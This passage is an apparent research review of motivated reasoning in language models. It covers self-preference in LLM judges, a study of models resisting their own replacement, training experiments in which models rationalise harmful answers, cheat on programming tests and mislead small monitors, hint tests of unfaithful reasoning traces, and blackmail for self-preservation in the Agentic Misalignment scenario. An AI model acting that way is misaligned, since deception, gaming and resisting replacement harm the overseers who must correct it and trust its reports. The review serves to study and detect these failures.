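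In the main experiments, which used older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, uncertainty about the right answer explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, where a judge preferred another model's wrong answer to its own, so the remaining 10.4% is not a typical result. Once this uncertainty was accounted for, self-preference was no longer statistically significant in about half the experiments, but several larger models still clearly preferred their own answers.

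A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct, and reject a different wrong answer for the same reason. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same incorrect answer. The results were consistent, though less precise.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) prevented judges from favouring their own phrasing by having every model use the same sentences. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, repeating this 30 times, and the judges scored the selections. The models still had recognisable tastes, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

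Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the difference was 0.003 on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). With all ten judges included, the difference was 0.18 in the simpler analysis, but it was not significant once they allowed the effect to vary between judges. The effect varied considerably, so an average near zero doesn't rule out that some judges favored their own selections.

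These studies disagree about how much self-preference remains after controls, partly because they control for different things. Ansari and colleagues hold each answer fixed but do not control for the judge's taste. Chae and colleagues remove phrasing as a factor and find almost no self-preference on average, even though the models had distinct preferences about content. Preferences about writing style may therefore explain much of the effect in long medical answers, but nobody has tested the same judges on both tasks.

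### Labels that carry no evidence

Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labeled each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The true source made no detectable difference. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

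This seems to conflict with the medical study, in which names slightly weakened the bias. But a judge can recognize its own work from a name only if it knows which model it is, whereas the label "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple developed a broader set of label tests. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to compare two summaries of a document under five conditions:

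| Condition | What the judge sees | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | The judge's baseline, including any lean towards one position |
| Truth | Labels saying whether a language model or a traditional program wrote each summary | The effect of the assigned labels |
| Flip | The same labels, exchanged | Whether verdicts follow the label when the text stays the same |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information | Whether any official-looking mark affects the verdict |
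| Reveal-After | Exchanged labels, then the original ones after the verdict | Whether correcting the labels changes a verdict already given |

In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The best verdict was therefore a tie, and the "true" labels were as arbitrary as the swapped ones.

Tapwal and colleagues measured the share of any change from the blind verdicts that went in the direction the label favoured. With an ordinary prompt, this share was 1.00 for all five judges in the Truth condition but close to zero in Flip. Judges that followed labels should have scored highly in both conditions. The observed pattern would be explained by judges drifting towards the same summary whenever any label appeared. The measure also ignores the size of the overall change, so a judge that changed one verdict in a thousand could score almost 1.

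In Reveal-After, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The exchanged labels had barely attracted them at first, so the changes may not reflect strong dependence on labels. The judges may instead have taken the correction as a hint that their answer was wrong. Showing them the same labels a second time would help separate these explanations.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge writes notes with quotations, can't edit them afterwards, and must base its scores on the notes alone. Changes after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%, and judges recognised 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs as ties, compared with almost none before. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The judge can see the labels while it writes its notes, so a preference could still influence which passages it quotes. Hiding the labels until the notes are fixed would prevent that.

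### One decision seen by the incumbent and its successor

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had each model decide whether a candidate should replace a deployed system, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate. They generated 1,000 scenarios with scores for both systems. The candidate always scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points.

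A model may reasonably decide that a small gain isn't worth the trouble of switching systems, but it should decide this whether it is the incumbent or the candidate to replace it. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model keeps the old system when the model is the incumbent but replaces that system when the model is the candidate.

This rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 Chat, 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that chose at random each time would have a rate of 25%, so rates near that level mean little by themselves. But random choices would produce the opposite reversal equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that the opposite reversal was extremely rare.

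They also asked models to decide as outsiders. The outsiders agreed more with the candidates' verdicts than with those of the most biased incumbents, so the inconsistency came mainly from incumbents resisting replacement. Incumbents often cited switching costs or proven reliability that were not in the scenario. As candidates, the same models dismissed such costs as negligible. The bias shrank as the candidate's lead grew, which fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it.

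More reasoning generally reduced the bias. In gpt-oss-20b, the bias rate fell from 69.8% with low reasoning effort to 37.9% with high effort. Enabling reasoning in Qwen3-8B lowered it from 85.6% to 41.6%. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning mainly produces better excuses for bias, at least on this task. However, some reasoning models recognised that they were being tested. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33.2% to 19.7%, although its rate varied so much between runs that this change may be noise.

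The prompt assigned both roles, so some models may have thought they were supposed to argue for their side. Telling the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B to put the company's utility above personal interests reduced its rate from 76.6% to 48.3%. When it was explicitly told to accept replacement, the rate was still 32.1%. Migliarini and colleagues attribute the remaining rate to a robust objective that competes with instructions, but it could also reflect a strong habit of staying in role.

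Tests that gave models their real names and published benchmark results came closer to measuring a trained preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. GPT-5.1 also favoured its own successor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect deference more than careful weighing of evidence.

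### Adopted roles and trained preferences

A preference learned in training should persist across prompts that don't mention it, unlike a role adopted from a prompt. But the two can combine. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured Kingo, an invented AI, almost without exception when told that it was Kingo. Training can't have given GPT-4o a preference for an AI that didn't exist, but may have given it a general tendency to favour whatever it identifies as, with the prompt determining which AI that is.

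An auditor can test whether a judge's bias depends on the identity assigned in the prompt or on the true source of the material by varying the two independently, as Chae and colleagues did with their labels. If the bias depends on the assigned identity, rewriting the prompt may be enough to correct the judge in that deployment. If it depends on the true source regardless of the prompt, the developer probably needs to train the judge further or use one from another model family. Hiding names will not help much, because names made little difference in the medical study.

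The Claude judges saw only Claude transcripts, so family loyalty may have contributed to the mislabelled refusals. The same design would show whether it did. An auditor could add refusals by other companies' models and, separately, tell the judge that it is one of those models. If the judge mislabelled refusals equally often in every combination, loyalty would be an unlikely explanation.

Auditors should also test a judge with its deployment prompt. An invented persona can create a bias that the deployed model doesn't have, as may have happened in the gun-control task. It can also hide an existing bias, because a model playing someone else may no longer respond as if its own interests were at stake.

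## Training experiments that install a preference and watch the reasoning

When a model adopts a persona, it is hard to tell what the model itself favours. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known preference into the model. They can also train identical copies of a model to hold opposite preferences, so any consistent difference in the copies' later reasoning must come from the training. Kunda recommended much the same comparison for people, but experimenters can rarely give a person a new preference.

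### Training towards risk, safety or harm

Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, towards five tendencies. They then tested each copy with a prompt containing a "constitution", a written set of principles that opposed the trained tendency.

| What the training rewarded | What the constitution asked for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Weighing the intent behind a request and its risks |
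| Recommending a gamble | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending the safe option | Recommending the gamble |
| Recommending a reward now | Recommending a larger reward later |
| Recommending a larger reward later | Recommending the reward now |

The harmful requests came from HarmBench. Some gambles had a higher average payoff than the safe option and others had a lower one, so neither seeking risk nor avoiding it was always right.

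Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. A program gave a response 1 point if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied, from 1 to 10.
3. The training procedure made the highest-scoring response to each question more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

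The copies usually reached the maximum score within ten rounds of training on about 230 questions. Howe and Carroll then tested them on about 60 new questions in each setting, with the opposing constitution in the prompt. The more training a copy had received, the less often it followed the constitution, and the more strained its reasoning became as it tried to reconcile its answers with the principles. In one trace, the model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry and so help society combat racism.

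The two settings about risk are the most informative. The copy trained towards safety found reasons to recommend the safe option when the constitution asked for the gamble, and the copy trained towards risk did the opposite. If Llama had been cautious from the start, its reasoning should have leaned towards safety in both cases. The result also shows that the effect doesn't depend on harmful content.

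The prompt may have made the effect stronger. In four of the settings, it told the model to give the answer it thought was right before working through the principles, which invites the model to defend that answer. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that had the model start with the principles. With this prompt, the models complied more often, but in most settings their compliance still fell as training continued.

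### Grading the traces

Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model from Google, to grade each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). They told it to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The grades rose during training in all five settings.

To check Gemini's grades, one of the two authors rated 50 randomly chosen traces from the eighth round of the copy trained towards immediate rewards. The author and Gemini gave the same grade in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case they gave opposite grades, 1 and 5. When Howe and Carroll counted grades of 1 and 2 as genuine and 3 to 5 as motivated, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.802.

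The agreement is good, but it covers one round of one setting, and the human rater knew what the study expected to find. Gemini was also given the constitution, so it could often detect that a trace was heading towards a violation. It may have graded some traces as motivated because their conclusion was wrong, even if the reasoning was an honest mistake. Adding traces from a model that had misread the constitution but had not been trained against it would help test this.

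### When the trace misleads the monitor

The small monitor that approved some violations only after reading the traces was an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. Howe and Carroll asked it whether each response followed the spirit of the constitution. The number of violations it missed because of the trace rose during training in every setting.

The traces misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the monitor, in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, regardless of how long training lasted. In one example, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the trained model recommended the immediate reward, partly because it "may not even need it in a year". Gemini accepted this as genuine reasoning.

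The count could have risen without the traces becoming more persuasive, because later rounds contained more violations and a monitor that accepted a constant share of bad excuses would have made more mistakes. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only because of the trace. An auditor would want to know what share of all violations the trace led the monitor to miss, and what share it helped the monitor catch.

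Howe and Carroll point out that developers usually use small monitors to save time and money. A developer could run the small monitor both with and without the trace, and send a case to a larger model whenever the two verdicts differ. This would catch the failures that Howe and Carroll counted, but it would require a second run and cause some false alarms. Sending only the cases the small monitor is unsure about wouldn't solve the problem, because the monitor may be confident when it is wrong.

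### Did training teach the preference or the excuses?

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and give no error bars. Every training example rewarded the unwanted tendency, which they consider unrealistic for a leading developer. They ask whether a dataset with only 5% of such examples would have a similar effect. The questions in their experiments were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model that needs written reasoning to solve a problem may be less able to distort that reasoning.

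The training rewarded responses for their answers but made the whole response more likely, including the reasoning trace. A copy of the model trained towards risk was therefore also trained to produce arguments for gambling. Some of its later excuses may have been arguments it learned this way.

Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *Thought Crime*. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the models rationalised their misbehaviour once reasoning was switched on, although the examples were malicious answers with no reasoning. So the fine-tuning could not have taught them these rationalisations directly. Howe and Carroll also say the study showed that such training can lead models to play down dangerous actions in their reasoning traces.

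Models can therefore produce excuses that their fine-tuning examples didn't contain, though they may have learned earlier, from human writing, that people who do harmful things tend to justify them.

### Training in a rule and then rewarding its violation

Howe and Carroll gave their models the constitution only in the test prompt. A deployed model has usually learned its rules in training too, so Khursheed and colleagues trained their models on both the rules and the opposing behaviour.

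The experimenters trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules. Three required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two required it to prefer America and certain cheeses, such as mild cheddar over Stilton. The experimenters included these two preferences so they could easily check whether the training had worked. The trained models nearly always picked the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did.

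Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain language. They tested the models on 313 new requests. In the original model, the share of rewritten requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% after 60 training steps. The models with the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched the original model after 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but they still reached 65%.

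The models differed more in how they reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules did not apply. The original model did this for 34%. It often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. In one trace, a model with the constitution dismissed a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". In another, it argued that using stolen credit cards was acceptable under the rule against harm because the crime was not lethal.

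This suggests that much of the motivated reasoning comes from a conflict between a rewarded behaviour and a learned rule. A model without a strong rule can simply answer. But Khursheed and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models that had the constitution on traces that considered the rules. These models probably discussed rules more often in all their traces, and a trace that discusses a rule before breaking it will usually contain an excuse. Comparing only traces that mention a rule would show how much of the difference between 92% and 34% remains.

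The experiment also tested whether models hold on to a rule better when the constitution gives a reason for it. One version gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. All three produced about the same amount of motivated reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

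In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. The models learned to cheat whether or not they had the constitution. On one of two test sets, three monitor models caught fewer of the cheats by models with the constitution. The researchers think these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot, so the result doesn't show that the models' reasoning misled the monitors. They also describe related work by Colognese and Ward (2026). In that work, models with an anti-cheating character that learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning and more often left the cheating out of their traces.

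### Loan decisions that follow nationality

A monitor can at least look for a trace that argues that a rule need not be followed. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of loan decisions, gives an example in which the trace doesn't mention the deciding factor.

The researchers told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, to assess whether applicants for a $5,000 loan were likely to repay it. The applications gave each person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Training rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model had learned the rule after about 150 training steps, and it followed the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Rewarding the model for favouring Americans instead gave essentially the same results.

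Nationality never appeared in the traces as a reason. It came up in 43.9% of cases, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only in restatements of the application. One matched pair of applications described a 65-year-old man with expenses $1,090 above his income. In its reasoning, the model treated the shortfall as minor when he was Canadian but as a sign of a high risk of default when he was American.

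An auditor who read only one of the traces would have little reason to suspect bias. Reading the two side by side makes the bias obvious, and counting approvals by nationality would also reveal it, but the auditor would have to suspect nationality already to make either comparison.

To test whether the trace affected the decision, the researchers took 1,200 cases in which the trace did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and had the model decide again with its original trace. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the trace had more influence than the changed nationality. When the model could add to the trace before deciding, 75% stayed the same.

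In a comment on the study, a reader argued that the nationality may already have determined the model's decision before it wrote the trace, which then served as a convenient record of that decision. The researcher who replied largely agreed. On this view, the trace still influences the final answer, but the financial arguments in it did not determine the decision. An auditor could therefore change the decision by editing the trace without learning what caused the original one.

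The researchers also trained models to decide by gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The models learned nearly all of these rules, but for most rules they seldom gave the attribute as a reason in their traces. Net income was the exception, but the stated reason could still mislead. In one version, the training rewarded approving people whose expenses exceeded their income. In one trace, the model called a $90 surplus too small to support a loan, and in another it called a $940 deficit insignificant. A model that graded the traces one at a time counted net income as an openly stated reason, but it couldn't detect that the standard changed between traces.

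The researchers note that Qwen's earlier training may have discouraged it from openly using nationality. The training scores also can't show whether the model came to favour Canadians or to believe that they repay their loans.

### Asking a model about its trained tendencies

If a trace leaves out the preference, an auditor could ask the model about it directly. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without training them to describe it, and the models could often describe it anyway. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

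In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models, training them to take financial risks, write insecure code, or lead another player to say a secret word. A very small change to a single layer was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game.

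They got similar results without retraining the model, by making a single fixed adjustment to its activations. The adjustment for risk had little effect on answers to questions about code, and vice versa. The models therefore seem to have learned something specific to each tendency, with no sign of a general ability to examine themselves.

Some of these answers may not involve self-knowledge. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model with a general tendency to favour anything risky would answer "risk" even if it had no information about its past choices. This explanation fits well with the fact that one adjustment can produce the answers.

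Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's descriptions of itself change when a tendency is trained away. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both of which can make a model more harmful in general. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged across the three sizes.

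| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Followed by correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Followed by secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it. But after the corrective trivia training, the self-ratings fell much further than measured harmfulness did. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the measured score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have been too optimistic about those models.

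Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much weaker self-knowledge in models without an installed tendency. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure in each school subject, and then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

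| Source of the prediction | Given a general description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI systems in general, and were more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models given a general description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

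These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments. Bozoukov and colleagues trained in a strong, uniform tendency and asked about its direction, while Blandfort and Pawar asked the harder question of where a weaker tendency would be more or less pronounced. Auditing a judge model is usually closer to the second case, since a judge might protect refusals about surveillance but label other conversations accurately. If such a judge denies favouring any outcome, its denial is weak evidence that it has no preference.

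Training a model to describe itself better can also change the behaviour it is meant to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, some predictions improved, but the behaviour also changed, so the models were partly describing what they had been like before the training.

### From installed preferences to unplanned ones

Howe and Carroll's opposite training runs are fairly strong evidence that training a tendency into a model can make it reason towards the trained answer. The loan study supports this, since changing one irrelevant fact changed how the model weighed the other facts. Both results suggest that a learned preference is entangled with the model's reasoning rather than acting only on the final label.

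It is less certain that the training installed a preference about outcomes. The models earned points for a type of answer, so they may instead have learned a habit of recommending gambles or approving Canadians. None of these experiments told the model that its answer would have a consequence and then reversed that consequence. The Claude judges, by contrast, changed their labels when only the stated consequence changed.

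An unplanned preference may also come from a small share of the training data and compete with many other tendencies, so it may appear only in close cases. Installed tendencies are usually stronger and more uniform, which should make them easier to detect. They may also be easier to remove, because a late round of training can add a tendency through a small change to the model. A preference that developed over the whole of training may not work the same way. The models that learned to cheat on programming tasks are somewhat closer to the unplanned case, since they were rewarded for passing the tests, but the experimenters had deliberately made it possible to cheat on every task.

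Combining an installed preference with a consequence test would address part of this gap. A researcher could train one copy of a judge to favour outcomes that preserve ethical refusals and another to favour outcomes that remove them, using choices that involve no labelling. Both copies would then label the same transcripts with the standard and reversed prompts. If preferences about outcomes cause the errors, the copies should make opposite mistakes, and each copy's mistakes should reverse when the consequence does. The training would not have taught either copy a new definition of "compliant", so different readings of the rubric would be a less likely explanation.

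## Tests on the written reasoning

The loan model's traces left out the nationality that determined its decisions. Researchers can look for similar omissions in models they haven't retrained. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it.

### Hint tests

A hint test usually has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the experimenter records the answer.
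2. The model answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The experimenter keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. A person or a judge model reads the traces from those cases and decides whether each one acknowledges the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

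Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using more explicit versions of the six hints. The table gives the share of traces that acknowledged each of the five written hints, according to two classifiers.

| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
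| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The classifiers disagree most about the professor hint. The keyword search accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Sonnet judged whether the conclusion depended on the hint. A trace can mention the professor, include a plan to check independently, and still end with the professor's answer. The keyword search would count this trace as faithful, although it may be the kind that an auditor looking for motivated reasoning wants to find.

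Based on Sonnet's verdicts, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact hints and classifier used.

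Some of these answers might also have changed without the hint. The sixth hint only moved the target option to first place, and answers switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 cases in the consistency test were also accidental switches, and none of those traces mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%, not 35.5%.

A keyword search also found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression. That word may be too strong, because the prompt asked the model to select an option and a short answer has little room for explanation. But an operator who keeps only the answers loses most of these mentions.

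*CoT Is Not Explainability* argued against treating reasoning traces as explanations, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is plausible if a faithful trace only has to record the steps taken. A hint might remind the model of a fact that supports the hinted answer, and the trace might report that fact accurately. But auditors looking for motivated error need to detect the hint's influence, which such a trace omits.

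OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests on a current model. A monitor model reads Astra's trace and judges whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, influenced the answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects a real influence with how often it correctly finds none. Astra's average score across these and other monitoring tests was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and reasoning in its own style may be easier for it to interpret.

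In two of the tests, Astra still scored lower when its traces were as long as its predecessor's. The change to the task shifted its answers, but the traces contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". In one of these tests, a set of health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did. Young found the reverse pattern, so an auditor should read both the trace and the answer.

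### Does the trace produce the answer?

A trace can mention every relevant factor and still have no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by altering the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stayed the same however early they cut, the answer was probably fixed before the model finished reasoning.

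In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The first model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so it had evidently used the figures in the trace.

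The table shows four of the eight tasks. The dependence score is 0 if altering the trace never changes the answer, and it rises the more often the answer changes.

| Task | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Dependence, trace cut short | Dependence, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
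| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three tasks with the lowest scores, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so traces did not help merely by giving the model more time to compute. Larger models generally depended less on their traces, probably because they could do more of the task without them.

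Later models also write reasoning they don't need. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

Neither test detects motivation. A model that already knows the answer to a school science question will ignore a damaged trace without favouring any outcome. A judge that reaches a verdict of "compliant" through a one-sided argument will depend heavily on its trace, so it would score well. An auditor could learn more by cutting a judge's traces short under both the standard and reversed prompts of a consequence test. If the two prompts produce different verdicts before the judge has written anything, the stated consequence affects the judge before it starts reasoning. If the verdicts diverge only as the trace gets longer, the written argument is probably helping to produce the error.

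### Sentences that state a motive

Models sometimes state a motive outright in their reasoning traces. In *Agentic Misalignment*, models blackmailed a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Their traces included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences influenced the decision to blackmail.

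Macar and colleagues collected traces that led to blackmail, 20 from each of four open reasoning models. For each sentence, they kept the text before it and let the model continue 100 times. They then compared the outcomes when the sentence was present with the outcomes when the model replaced it with something different in meaning. Models often return to an idea after the sentence expressing it is replaced, so the researchers repeated the process until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience.

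Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and usually stayed out after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the distribution of outcomes, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 (zero means two distributions are identical). Removing sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation may not meaningfully drive the blackmail in these scenarios. Their experiment is good evidence that the sentences about self-preservation had little influence, but weaker evidence about the preference for survival itself. A model with that preference could look for leverage and plan a threat without writing that it wants to survive. Removing the statement doesn't change the situation in the prompt, the earlier reasoning or the model's trained tendencies. Testing the preference would require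 changing what the blackmail achieves, for example so that it no longer helps the model survive.

When a Claude judge writes that a "non-compliant" label would train future models to obey harmful orders, that sentence may likewise have helped produce the judge's label or merely accompanied it. The consequence test shows that the stated use of the labels affected them, but not that the judges' written discussion of that use did.

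Macar and colleagues also found that tests using handwritten insertions can underestimate the influence of a trace. They added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern to traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated at that point in the trace had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. A model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit its own reasoning. This may also explain some of the low dependence that Lanham and colleagues measured when they inserted mistakes.

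### How an unmentioned hint works

Resampling can also show where an unmentioned influence enters a trace. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a set of exam questions that included a professor's wrong answer as a hint. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

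Macar and colleagues then gave the model the same question without the hint, together with the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on. The model completed each partial trace 100 times. The share of completions giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

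This closely resembles the selective search that Kunda described in people. It also helps explain why reading the trace may not reveal the problem. Without the hint, the same model continued from the biased sentences without immediately rejecting them, so each step must have looked reasonable enough.

However, the hint does not explain all of the gradual rise. As a model reads more of any trace that ends in a wrong answer, it will probably move towards that answer. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the pattern is specific to hints. This objection applies less to the drop in "Wait", because that result comes from comparing all the traces with and without hints.

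### Prior beliefs at both stages

A trace can also be one-sided because the model already believes something. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this by dividing the process into two stages. In the first, the model reads a question, *Q*, and writes a rationale, *R*. In the second, it reads both and gives an answer, *A*. If *B* is the model's prior belief about the question, then:

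P(*R*, *A* | *Q*, *B*) = P(*R* | *Q*, *B*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*, *B*)

The first term is the probability of writing a particular rationale, and the second is the probability of giving a particular answer after reading it. *B* appears in both because a belief could bias the argument, how the model uses it, or both.

Wan and colleagues estimated the belief from the probabilities a model gave each option when it answered immediately, and counted it as strong if most of the probability was on one option. In their main analysis, of Mistral 7B on questions about everyday knowledge, when the belief was strong, the rationales tended to be shorter, give fewer reasons against the other options, and support the immediate answer more often. The quality of the rationale also mattered less at the second stage when the belief was strong.

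They also had one model answer using another's rationale. They looked only at questions where the rationale was sufficient for an answer but contradicted the answering model's own immediate answer. OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral's rationale in 78% of cases when its own belief was weak and in 50% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, Mistral followed OLMo's rationale in 83% of cases when its belief was weak and in 51% when it was strong.

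The findings are correlations from three small models. Resisting a contrary argument isn't necessarily bias, since a Bayesian with a strong prior would also resist it. Rationales that ignore the alternatives are a little more suspicious, but they too may have an innocent explanation, which is that the questions were easy.

A one-sided trace is weak evidence of a preference, because traces can be one-sided even when a model has no obvious reason to favour either answer. On these questions about everyday objects, the traces still leaned towards what the model already believed. This fits the possibility Kunda raised, that once a motive has suggested a conclusion, ordinary confirmation bias could produce most of the bias in the reasoning that follows.

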